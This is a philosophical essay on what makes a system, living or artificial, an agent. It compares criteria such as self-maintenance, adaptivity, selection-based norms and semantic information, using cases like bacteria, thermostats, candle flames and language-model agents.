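# When is an artificial system an agent? Self-maintenance, context sensitivity and intervention sensitivity as criteria

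## What is being asked when a machine is called an agent?

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. A person who dives off a cliff into the sea is acting, unlike one who slips and falls in, though the two falls may look much the same. Computer scientists use "agent" more widely, for robots, trading programs, game-playing software and, in recent years, systems built around large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of them do not claim that these machines act as people do. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any machine does, and about what would show it.

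### Two senses of the word

In the engineering sense, an agent is any system that takes in observations and puts out actions. A well-known version, in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors (motors, switches, a screen), which includes a thermostat. The definition suits an engineer who wants one vocabulary for very different systems, but it gives little help with the harder question of what makes a system an agent. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) objected that most such definitions use words like "perception", "action" and "goal" without explaining them. This is a problem because anyone unsure whether a robot is an agent will be just as unsure whether it acts.

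An agent in the full sense does things itself, for goals or norms that are in some sense its own. A norm here is a standard by which a state or action counts as better or worse, and it is the system's own if it does not depend on a designer or observer to set it. Nearly all the disagreement is about what "itself" and "its own" require.

Even within engineering, the word "agent" has become loose. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One describes a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other describes programs that learn by reward to play hide and seek. In 2024 Anthropic reserved the word for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building such systems,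 applied it wherever a language model decides which step of an application runs next. A program in which a model only picks one of two branches seems to fit LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's. Bent proposes speaking of degrees of "agenticness" and leaving the philosophical notion of agency alone. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes a similar drift in the literature from "agent" to "agentic", and treats much of the older usage as metaphor.

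People often confuse these senses, however. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium that the Canadian research consortium IVADO held in May 2026, partly because this confusion leads public and even scientific discussion to credit software with choices and intentions. The philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued there that an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends, whereas people assign an AI system its ends. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car, which can choose sub-goals and routes but not the destination, which the passenger sets. Yet having goals that come from outside cannot by itself rule out agency, or humans would not be agents either. Jeff Sebo, another philosopher at the symposium, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose aims also owe much to biology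 and upbringing.

### The standard account of action

Philosophers define most other accounts of agency by contrast with one that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the core of that account is that intentional action is primary and other action derives from it. Suppose you intentionally turn on a light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is unintentional but still something you did, either because it is the same event as turning on the light, under another description, or because turning on the light caused it.

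Davidson added a causal theory of what makes an action intentional. An event is an intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way and also show why it made sense from the agent's point of view. For example, your desire for a drink and your belief that there is water in the kitchen together cause you to walk there. Many later philosophers add intentions as a separate kind of state, which guides plans over time. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand slips. The right mental state has caused the right movement, but he has not acted. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general terms what went wrong, and this remains the theory's most persistent problem.

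The standard theory is hard to apply to infants, animals and machines because it requires agents to have beliefs, desires and intentions. It usually treats these as mental representations, states whose content, such as *that there is water in the kitchen*, can serve as a premise in reasoning. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have them. On that view, a baby who reaches for a toy does not act, and neither does a dog digging up a bone. Others ascribe such states to an animal whenever they best explain its behaviour, but it is often unclear which explanation is best. Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, a simpler mechanism with no represented content, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as a desire can. With machines, the verdict depends on what one takes mental states to be. If ascribing them is justified whenever it yields good predictions (Daniel Dennett's "intentional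 stance"), there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. If a system must really have internal states with the right contents, it is far from clear whether any machine qualifies, because philosophers do not agree on what having such contents consists in.

Defenders of the classical approach can reply that it describes intentional agency, one central kind, and leaves room for simpler kinds. That seems right, but it gives no account of the simpler kinds. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, treats this as the approach's chief limitation, because starting from intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms.

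### Minimal agency

Researchers are therefore interested in minimal agency, the simplest form of agency in the full sense, which does not require language, deliberation or consciousness. The usual reference is a paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who begin with a description they hope nobody will contest, that an agent is a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they draw three requirements. The system must mark itself off as an individual, without an observer drawing the boundary. It must be a source of the interaction with its surroundings. It must also regulate that interaction by norms that its own organisation generates.

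Their examples show that a system can meet some of the three requirements for agency without meeting the others. A gas in a container is not an individual, since only the walls hold it together. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and is the source of the movement, but the movement doesn't serve any of that person's norms. A kitten warmed by its mother gets what it needs to stay alive, but the mother does the regulating. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three requirements, so it counts as an agent.

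Whether a machine could also meet these conditions is less settled than summaries suggest. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that the supporting network of processes might consist of neural patterns or social habits instead of chemical reactions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, presents their account as requiring metabolism, which would imply that artificial systems lack even minimal agency. Barandiaran and colleagues do hold that existing artefacts fall well short of the conditions. At the IVADO symposium seventeen years later, Barandiaran still described contemporary AI as intelligence without agency.

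Chai and Railton require much less for agency. They list seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to anchor has them to a small degree, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and starts up when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that both have some claim to agency. The two accounts agree on what the vacuum cleaner does but disagree on whether it matters that clean floors make no difference to it.

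### Agents and mechanisms

A bacterium and a human body are both mechanisms, if "mechanism" means a physical thing whose parts obey physical laws. In that sense, the question people often ask, whether a machine is an agent or only a mechanism, offers a misleading choice. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) illustrates this by comparing energies. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule, yet it may set millions of people travelling to another country. Pushing their bodies there would take at least a billion joules. The travellers' bodies supply that energy, without any immaterial force, and are organised so that a faint sound can direct it.

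Whether a system is an agent depends on the kind of organisation it has. A mousetrap produces a large response to a small trigger, but that does not make it an agent. A tornado sustains its own pattern for a while, but it vanishes when the weather changes, and nothing in it works to prevent that. A living cell makes the molecules it consists of and regulates what crosses its membrane, so its organisation persists while its material is replaced. Barandiaran holds that agency begins with this kind of organisation.

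Some writers use "mechanism" more narrowly, to contrast with goal-directed systems. Barandiaran cites the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, for whom a mechanism is a system whose effects vary with its starting conditions, while a goal-directed system varies its means to reach a fixed goal. A foraging animal, for example, goes round an obstacle in its path. But a thermostat does something similar in a small way when it runs the heating for longer because a window is open in winter. Walsh's contrast therefore separates goal-directed systems from the rest without showing whose goal it is. A sceptic may add that talk of goals is only shorthand for a very long physical description. Barandiaran answers that someone would still have to explain why the shorthand works for some systems and not for others.

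The useful question is what kind of organisation makes a mechanism an agent. Outward behaviour is an uncertain guide to this because quite different internal processes can produce the same performance, as *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out.

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, conscious or morally responsible, or has moral status. Intelligence is skill at solving problems, and on some definitions, such as the one in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), even a highly intelligent system is not an agent if it lacks a required element such as standing intent. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, and minimal agency does not require this. A system is morally responsible if it can fittingly be praised or blamed for what it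 does, whereas a cat that knocks over a vase has acted but deserves neither. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, which affects how others may treat it. These properties may well be linked to agency, but each link needs its own argument. Sebo, for instance, ties responsibility and moral status more closely to agency that involves beliefs, desires and reflection than to minimal agency.

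### Language models and language-model agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers developers fit to an enormous body of text until it predicts well how a text continues. Given some text, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building a reply one token at a time. Further training makes the replies follow instructions. At this stage the system only produces text. It becomes a language-model agent when a programmer places it in a loop with memory and tools. The surrounding software treats certain outputs as commands, for example to search the web, run code or change a file. It carries them out and adds the results to the text the model receives next. Stored notes let a task continue over many rounds, and a user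 typically supplies the goal in a sentence or two.

In the engineering sense, the border between agents and other systems is not sharp. In a remark that Bent quotes, the computer scientist Andrew Ng puts a single prompt to a model clearly on one side and a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly on the other, with a grey zone between them. On the full sense, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told the IVADO symposium that language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The loop also makes it unclear, as it seldom is with animals, what the candidate for agency is. It could be the model, which may serve thousands of users at once, or one run of the whole arrangement.

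### Three criteria and six cases

Three properties have a claim to mark the difference between an agent and a mere mechanism.

- Normative self-maintenance: the system acts by norms that arise because it must keep itself within the conditions under which it can exist, or else cease to exist. This would explain how a goal can be the system's own.
- Context sensitivity: its behaviour varies with what is relevant in the circumstances, including circumstances for which nobody provided in advance.
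- Intervention sensitivity: when someone alters the consequences of its actions, or their value to it, its behaviour changes appropriately. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) works with a definition of this type, on which an agent would adapt its policy (the rule that takes it from situation to action) if it were aware that its decisions affected the world differently.

A 2025 proposal combines self-maintenance, context sensitivity and intervention sensitivity. This calls for caution because, according to *A Matter of Time* (2026), some of the organisational conditions behind agency can be present without the others, especially in engineered and collective systems.

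Six cases, ranging from very simple to disputed, help to test the criteria. A candle flame sustains itself by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it. A thermostat compares room temperature with a setting that a person chose, and switches the heating on or off. A swimming bacterium such as *E. coli* changes how its flagella rotate as the concentration of a nutrient rises or falls. On balance this carries it towards food, although it registers only a sequence of concentrations, not its position.

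A digger wasp drags paralysed prey to its burrow. In a much-repeated story, the wasp leaves the prey at the entrance while it inspects the burrow, and if an observer meanwhile moves the prey a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, time after time. A game-playing program such as DeepMind's AlphaZero learns chess or Go by playing against itself and finds moves that no human taught it, but its designers fixed what counts as winning. A language-model agent may pursue a goal that somebody typed in, working for hours in a setting that its developers never foresaw.

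## Why might a system's own persistence give it goals of its own?

If someone turns a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees down to 15, its target changes, and nothing about the device made 20 better than 15. The thermostat also keeps existing whether the room is warm or cold, so a heating failure in January leaves the people in the house worse off but doesn't affect the thermostat.

A living cell, by contrast, dies unless it keeps taking in matter and energy to replace its molecules as they break down. Ezequiel Di Paolo calls this condition precariousness: the system's parts or processes would run down without its own continued activity. Some circumstances therefore allow the cell to go on existing and others do not, and the cell's organisation determines which. Oxygen, for example, keeps many bacteria alive and poisons others, whether or not anyone is there to observe it.

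Those who argue this way conclude that some outcomes are good or bad for the organism itself, by a standard that nobody set. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who in 1968 contrasted the existence of living things with mere inertia. A stone stays a stone without doing anything, but an organism's existence depends on "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all".

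Hardly anyone disputes the biology, but people disagree about two inferences drawn from it. The first is from what an organism needs to what is good for it, and the second is from what is good for it to what it does.

### Self-production and regulation

The argument grew out of the theory of autopoiesis ("self-production"), which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in the 1970s. *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) reproduces their definition of an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components. These components interact in ways that continually regenerate the network, and they also make the machine a distinct unit in space. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting substances close enough to keep reacting. A car factory is not autopoietic, because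 the cars it makes do not make the factory.

Maturana and Varela thought that autopoiesis was both necessary and sufficient for the organisation of living things. In a passage quoted in Protevi's *Autopoiesis outline*, they describe an autopoietic machine as a homeostatic system that keeps its own organisation constant. This can make a cell sound like an elaborate thermostat, but a thermostat does not fall apart when the room gets too cold. Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, trace this reading of autopoiesis to the cybernetician Ross Ashby and reject it because, they argue, autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability.

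Maturana and Varela did not at first think that self-production, which they called autopoiesis, gave organisms purposes. Their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* has a chapter called "Dispensability of Teleonomy" (teleonomy is the apparent purposiveness of living things), which opens with a section called "Purposelessness". Varela later changed his mind and argued, in a paper with Andreas Weber, that autopoiesis gives organisms an intrinsic teleology, meaning purposes of their own.

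Self-production alone is a poor basis for that claim because it is all or nothing. A bacterium in rich broth and a bacterium with minutes to live are both producing themselves, and the definition gives no reason to call either state better. Barrett calls the original framework "purely proscriptive" because it only rules out what would end the system.

In 2005, Di Paolo proposed a remedy called adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits of its viability. Suppose a cell can survive as long as its store of sugar stays above a certain level. A cell that merely produces itself carries on until the store falls below that level, and then dies. An adaptive cell responds while the store is still falling. Di Paolo divided this response into phases: the system senses a harmful tendency, starts a mechanism to counter it, and switches the mechanism off once the tendency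 reverses. Conditions can therefore be better or worse for the cell while it is still alive, and its behaviour depends on which they are. Barrett agrees that adaptivity clarifies how self-production could make things matter to an organism, but thinks it still leaves the nature of value unexplained.

### What the three conditions require

These ideas underlie Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's three requirements for minimal agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

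A regress argument supports individuality. An observer can treat a table, a pen, a lamp and a computer as one system, a "workplace", but only the observer's interests unite them. If an agent's unity also depended on an observer, that observer would already have to be a unified agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. The regress stops only with a system that marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does.

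Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is a source of the interaction, and this turns out to be hard to define. Energy seems a promising measure. A cell that pumps ions out through its membrane spends energy, while a cell that takes in water by passive osmosis does not, and only the pumping looks like something the cell does, even if the osmosis benefits it. But a gliding bird spends very little energy and is surely acting. Statistical measures of which changes come first also run into trouble, because a dive and an accidental fall differ physically for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker notion, modulation, which they express in three equations. In slightly simplified notation:

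- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), during an interval T

S is the agent's state and E is the environment's state, and each changes in a way that depends on both. Q stands for all the conditions that shape their interaction, and p for the conditions that the agent can change. The interaction is asymmetric because the environment has no equation corresponding to the one for p. For example, a diver standing on solid ground can change that condition with a few muscle movements, and gravity then causes the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this treatment of modulation is incomplete.

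Normativity is the further requirement that the modulation can succeed or fail by the system's own standard. An animal can fail to find water, for example, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity.

The resulting definition has two clauses. With respect to a particular interaction with its environment, a system is an agent if and only if:

- it is autonomous, meaning that it is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, each would tend to run down in isolation, and the whole depends on conditions in the environment; and
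- it modulates the interaction adaptively, meaning that it alters the constraints on the interaction in a way that helps to maintain some of the processes it consists of.

A system is an agent "with respect to a particular interaction", so the same person can be an agent when she reaches for a cup but not when her hand trembles.

### Where the flame fails

On a generous reading, a candle flame satisfies this definition's autonomy clause. The burning, melting and vaporising of the wax depend on one another, and if any of them stops, so do the others. The flame also depends on outside conditions, such as a supply of oxygen.

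A candle flame needs certain conditions to keep burning, but it fails the clause about adaptive modulation because it does not change how it draws on its surroundings to restore those conditions when they are lacking. It melts the wax that fuels it, but it does not melt more when the wax runs low. Instead, the flame shrinks, gives off less heat and so tends to melt less.

A stricter account excludes the flame sooner. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes the version defended by Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, which requires "closure of constraints", meaning that the structures that channel a system's processes must together produce and maintain one another. A cell makes the enzymes and the membrane that channel its chemistry. A candle's wick channels molten wax to the flame, but a candle-maker put the wick there, and the flame burns it away instead of maintaining it.

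*E. coli* passes both versions. Its metabolism is a network of the required kind. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often when nutrient concentration is rising, so runs toward the nutrient last longer. In the equations, p is how often the flagella reverse their rotation. The cell's own state changes p, which brings the cell more nutrient, and the nutrient sustains the metabolism that powers the flagella.

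Barandiaran and colleagues specify that the bacterium's movement must depend on its metabolism. If the cell climbed a gradient in the same way whether or not it could use the substance, or whether or not it was short of food, it would be following a sign that usually goes with food, and its need would play no part in regulating the movement.

*A Matter of Time* groups Barandiaran and colleagues with those who equate agency with robust goal-directedness. It argues that this test is too permissive because flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable behaviour. That criticism is fair to definitions that mention only stability, but it does not seem to apply to Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. A thermostat fails their autonomy clause because its parts do not run down when someone takes it off the wall, and a flame fails their modulation clause. *A Matter of Time* also sets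 a stricter requirement, that an agent must adjust how it interacts with its environment in light of possible futures.

### From needs to norms

A flame needs oxygen, but nobody thinks it ought to have oxygen or that it has failed when it goes out. Why should a bacterium's need for sugar mean it ought to swim towards sugar?

Fulda raises a version of this objection. If an animal has a goal, some responses are appropriate in given circumstances and others are not. Whether a response is causally necessary for the animal's survival is a different kind of fact. A robust organism can often secure the same result in several ways, so its actual response may be sufficient for survival without being necessary. Knowing what that response contributed to survival would also not tell us what the animal should have done in different circumstances.

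Defenders can reply that norms require more than needs, which the flame has too. The bacterium also regulates its interactions with its surroundings, this regulation can go wrong, and the bacterium's own organisation determines what counts as going wrong. Roots ought to grow towards water only in the sense that a plant does badly if its roots don't, which gives nobody a reason to water it. A critic may insist that nothing counts as a norm unless someone can understand it as a reason. Bacteria then have no norms, but the disagreement is now largely about how to use the word "norm".

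A more serious difficulty is that a standard can apply to an organism without influencing what the organism does. In 2014, Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert distinguished establishing a norm from following one. They modelled a very simple metabolism with two variables, the amount of food and the amount of chemicals that catalyse their own production. Some combinations of the two let the system continue, and others lead to collapse. For the combinations that lead to collapse, Barandiaran and Egbert calculated how much more food the system would need to become viable again. The resulting map, which they call a normative field, ranks the system's states without drawing on anybody's preferences. But the system need not respond to the ranking. In the model, the tendency to seek food was a separate addition, and Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledged that the system followed its norms blindly. Similarly,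 people near a strong source of radiation do not move away from it, even though it harms them, because they cannot sense it.

This suggests that behaviour is guided by a norm only if a difference between better and worse for the organism influences the behaviour at the time. It is not enough that the behaviour happens to be beneficial, or that it benefited the organism's ancestors. The organism need not consciously recognise values. People often shift in a chair because of a vague discomfort, without knowing what is wrong or what would help, and stop when the discomfort goes. A cell might do something comparable by responding to a proxy, such as the concentration of one nutrient, that usually rises and falls with its prospects. It is hard to say, though, when the system itself is using such a proxy.

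In experiments by Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues, metal beads are placed in a shallow dish of oil and exposed to a high voltage, 26,000 volts in one set-up. In less than a minute the beads form a branching tree, which repairs itself after damage, moves towards sources of energy and changes shape to get round obstacles. This looks like an animal foraging, but measurements of the current show that the system tends towards states in which it dissipates energy faster, and the tree's survival may be only a by-product of this. The tree affects some of the conditions that steer it, such as the distribution of charge on the surface of the oil, but the experimenters provide the voltage, the oil and the dish. It is therefore unclear whether there is an individual here whose norm the movement serves.

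The case is stronger for a bacterium, because it builds the receptors and motors it uses to detect sugar and swim towards it. But no one has yet fully explained how the processes that establish a real organism's norms also drive its behaviour, so the argument from persistence is a plausible sketch for now.

### Acting against one's own survival

Male antechinuses, small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop anaemia, heavy parasite loads, liver damage and internal bleeding. They die soon afterwards. Males that researchers kept from mating lived longer. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne use this example in *Biological agency* (2025), which criticises the idea that organisms in general are agents. The example is hard to reconcile with the view that an organism's basic goal is to keep itself going.

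Many failures also do not threaten survival. An animal that misses an insect usually lives to try again. Fulda argues that if goals are whatever an organism must achieve to exist, failure is all-or-nothing, and we cannot say that an organism is alive but functioning badly.

Adaptivity answers much of Fulda's objection. It was meant to allow for states that are worse for an organism without being fatal, and an animal that misses an insect has less energy in reserve. Barandiaran and colleagues add that an organism may counteract a tension or imbalance that does not directly endanger it.

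If neural patterns and social habits can also be self-sustaining networks, as Barandiaran and colleagues allow, a hunger striker might sustain a commitment at the expense of her body. It is much less clear what the male antechinus sustains by mating until it dies. If it sustains its lineage, the norm seems to belong to the lineage rather than to the animal. If it sustains a self-reinforcing drive to mate, then almost any stubborn pattern of behaviour, including an addiction, could have norms of its own, and the argument loses the connection with life and death that made it persuasive. Precarious existence may still explain how a system can have any goals of its own, even if it does not explain every goal the system has.

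### Norms from a history of selection

Natural selection easily explains why male antechinuses mate frantically, because males that did so left more offspring. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan have built an account of biological norms on this kind of explanation. On their view, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping sound, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce. A heart too malformed ever to pump still has that function, and so counts as defective, because it belongs to a lineage of hearts that pumped.

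This account also explains mistakes well. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently because they mistake the surface for water. This need not harm the insect, so the insect's own persistence does little to explain why the behaviour is a mistake. History explains it, because the insect is responding to a cue that used to indicate water. DiFrisco and Gawne go further and hold that goal-directedness is simply adaptation, except in humans and perhaps a few other animals with complex brains.

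If selection can create norms, perhaps training can too. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts a neural network to improve its score. One could say that the resulting circuits exist because of what they contributed to the score, and therefore have functions and can malfunction, even though the network does nothing to maintain itself.

One reply is that what is good for a system now does not seem to depend on its history. Suppose some molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a living bacterium. The copy would have no ancestors, so on the selection account its flagella would have no function and it could not make a mistake. Yet without sugar it would starve like any other bacterium. Defenders of the selection account can accept this result and say that biology need not account for such coincidences. The self-maintenance account therefore explains the copy better than the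 selection account does, but explains the insects less well.

They can be compatible, however. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball compares goal-directedness with hunger. Hunger is adaptive, but that leaves open how bodies produce it and what animals do about it. Ball thinks evolution gives organisms goals, which are then as much a feature of the organism as its shape. If so, a norm can originate in selection and still be the organism's own.

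Training could give a system norms of its own only if it produced a system with something to lose. What a selection process favours need not be good for the thing it shapes, as the antechinus shows. A network that gives a wrong answer after its training has ended keeps the same parameters. It has fallen short of the standard its developers trained it to meet, much as a blunt tin-opener falls short of the standard for tin-openers, but nothing has gone badly for the network. Evidence about particular artefacts is needed to show whether any of them has something to lose.

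### Goals without self-maintenance

Another approach requires neither self-maintenance nor history. Fulda contrasts constitutive accounts of agency, which start from how a system is organised inside, with dynamical accounts, which start from what it does across a range of circumstances. Denis Walsh, the main defender of dynamical accounts, identifies a goal as something the system reaches persistently and flexibly, by holding its course against disturbances or changing course when it has to. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left. *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled pond organism, has several ways of avoiding an irritant and switches between them in a non-random order.

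According to Fulda, saying that a system does one thing in order to achieve another means that it would have done something else if the goal had required it, and would have acted differently if the goal had been different. Researchers can test such claims by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same, or changing the goal while the circumstances stay the same. A description of the chemical pathway inside a bacterium explains how it came to swim up a glucose gradient, but we can't infer from that description alone that the bacterium would have reached the glucose by some other means if the pathway had failed.

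The dynamical account can treat mating as a goal of the antechinus, which pursues mates persistently and flexibly whatever this does to its health. But DiFrisco and Gawne object that persistence and flexibility also occur where there is no goal. Animals reach death from many different starting points and despite many disturbances, yet death is not their goal. Fulda's version of the account answers this example by defining a goal as a state that the system reaches by drawing selectively on its repertoire of responses to what its surroundings offer. Animals do not adjust their behaviour to make sure they die, so death is not a goal on this definition.

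A guided missile is a harder case because it adjusts its behaviour to reach its target. Fulda excludes missiles and thermostats on the grounds that their goals come from their design, whereas natural systems determine their own. Explaining that difference requires an account of where goals come from, which the argument from self-maintenance is meant to provide.

Fulda concludes that each approach lacks what the other provides. Constitutive accounts show how agency fits into the physical world but turn explanations by goals into ordinary causal explanations. Dynamical accounts preserve what is distinctive about explanation by goals but leave out how the organism works inside. Fulda therefore proposes combining them in two stages. Biologists would first identify agency by large-scale behaviour, as physicists do with viscosity. Honey, water and milk consist of different molecules, but all resist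 flowing to some degree, and one theory covers them all. Biologists would then use closure of constraints to explain what enables organisms to behave as agents.

If agency is like viscosity, self-maintenance may be how organisms become agents without being what agency consists in, and something built very differently might also be an agent. But the comparison is limited, because the central question about agency in the full sense is whether it is the system's own, and nobody asks that about honey's viscosity. Internal organisation therefore matters more to agency than molecules do to viscosity.

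### Does biology need the concept?

DiFrisco and Gawne call biological agency "a concept without a research program" in their paper's subtitle, and they find no evidence that it could advance experimental work. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has agency and pursues the goal of healing does not help explain why it heals. Biologists can already explain healing in detail through signalling molecules, inflammation and cell division, and talk of a goal does not predict when healing will fail. DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody could test whether the whole organism, rather than some part of it, caused a process, because there is no way to intervene on the whole without intervening on its parts. They suspect that the word's appeal comes from human psychology. Samir Okasha, who distinguishes real agents from systems that merely behave as if they were agents, said in Quanta Magazine's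 *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) that "agency" is often just a fancy synonym for the ability to respond in different ways.

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticise a 2022 paper by Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh, which presents agency as filling gaps that gene-centred explanations leave. They are less critical of accounts based on self-maintenance, which describe how cells keep themselves going. They accept this as a legitimate subject but think it could be described without the word "agency".

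Ball accuses them of a category error. He agrees that organisms work by mechanisms and that some writers on agency have suggested otherwise. But he thinks agency is something for biologists to explain, like photosynthesis, rather than an alternative to mechanistic explanation. We could replace every mention of photosynthesis with a description of light absorption and electron transfer, yet nobody thinks this makes the concept useless. Adaptation is not a full explanation either, since we can learn from it that foxes chase hares but not whether a particular fox will give up because it is not very hungry or has cubs to look after. The theory of agency Ball imagines would explain in general terms how organisms combine such considerations and settle conflicts between goals.

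Ball's reply answers the suspicion that agency must be mystical, but it is less effective against the complaint about research. Photosynthesis became an accepted concept in biology because researchers worked out what it consists of and could measure it, and agency has not reached that point. Quanta Magazine reports that the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter want a proper theory of agency that could support a research programme, and that no such theory exists yet. Potter would begin by developing ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Sultan maintains that her claim, that agency is widespread among organisms, is already testable.

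The self-maintenance account is fairly strong here because it makes a prediction that an experiment could prove false. If a bacterium's need for food regulates its swimming, then a change in its metabolism should alter how it swims even when the nutrients around it stay the same.

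## Has any artefact been shown to act for its own continuation?

A bacterium is likely to starve if its swimming doesn't depend on where the food is. A thermostat's switching depends on the temperature of the room, but the thermostat would last just as long without that connection. This suggests testing any system, living or artificial, by disrupting the connection between its behaviour and its surroundings and checking whether it becomes less likely to last.

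Researchers have run this test on simulated foragers. Others have searched simulated worlds for patterns that maintain themselves. These are the best candidates so far for artefacts that act for their own continuation, although they need no food or energy. Language models are weaker candidates, even though they can do far more.

### Measuring what information does for survival

A warm rock carries information about whether the sun has been shining, but this makes no difference to the rock. Standard information theory counts that correlation in the same way as a bird's memory of where it hid its food. To distinguish the two, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call any correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that is causally necessary for the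 system to go on existing.

To apply the definition, a researcher divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, chooses a period from time 0 to time τ, and specifies how probable each combination of starting states is, p(x₀, y₀). The other definitions build on these choices:

- The syntactic information is the mutual information I(X₀; Y₀), the number of bits that the state of the environment reveals about the state of the system. It is zero if the two are statistically independent.
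- Full scrambling replaces p(x₀, y₀) with p(x₀)p(y₀). The system and the environment are in each of their states as often as before, but the state of one no longer goes with the state of the other.
- A viability function V measures how far the system still exists at time τ. The viability value of the information is ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).
- Partial scrambling removes some distinctions and keeps others. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that a partial scrambling can leave while V stays the same.

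Suppose a forager must go north or south to find food, which is equally likely to be in either place. It survives with probability 0.9 if it goes to the food and 0.1 if it goes the other way. When its internal state tracks the food, it always goes to the food, so it survives with probability 0.9. When the tracking is scrambled, it goes to the food only half the time, and its probability of surviving is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The difference, 0.4, is the viability value of its information. If its state also tracks whether a nearby pebble is black or white, it has two bits of syntactic information. Scrambling the bit about the pebble leaves its probability of surviving at 0.9, so only the bit about the food is semantic.

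Survival probability stands in here for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's own viability function, which is the negative of the Shannon entropy of the system's final state:

V = Σ p(x_τ) log p(x_τ)

Entropy is low when a system is reliably in one of a few states. Very few of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system whose state could be almost anything is probably not alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept survival probability as a natural alternative to negative entropy, but it requires someone to specify which states count as alive, and that is extremely hard even for *E. coli*. Negative entropy doesn't require this, but a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a human who somehow turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability.

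Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the measure with rocks, hurricanes and birds. Rocks swapped between fields are about as intact a year later as if they had stayed put. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is still a hurricane an hour later. But a bird that has hidden its food and is then moved to a different forest cannot find it, and is more likely to die. Information about its surroundings therefore contributes a lot to the bird's survival, but very little to the persistence of the rock or the hurricane.

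They also worked through a small computer model, in which food lies in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is, and eats any food within one step. It has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information about the food. However, it can eat immediately if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at one end, at the other end or somewhere in the middle. That takes about 1.37 bits, so roughly 60 per cent of its information is semantic.

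Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system could count as more of an autonomous agent the more semantic information it has. Researchers might then find agents automatically by searching for the boundaries and timescales at which semantic information is highest. This would be a considerable advance on definitions that need an observer to identify the agent first, but they left it for future work.

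A smoke alarm shows why a high score is not enough for agency. If someone scrambled the link between smoke and the alarm, so that it sounded at random, more fires would destroy both the house and the alarm. The alarm's information therefore helps it survive, but people put out the fires, much as the mother cat regulates her kitten's temperature by warming it. A researcher might separate such cases by scrambling information in the other direction as well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention this possibility, with the example of an artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. The person's survival depends on what the device registers about them.

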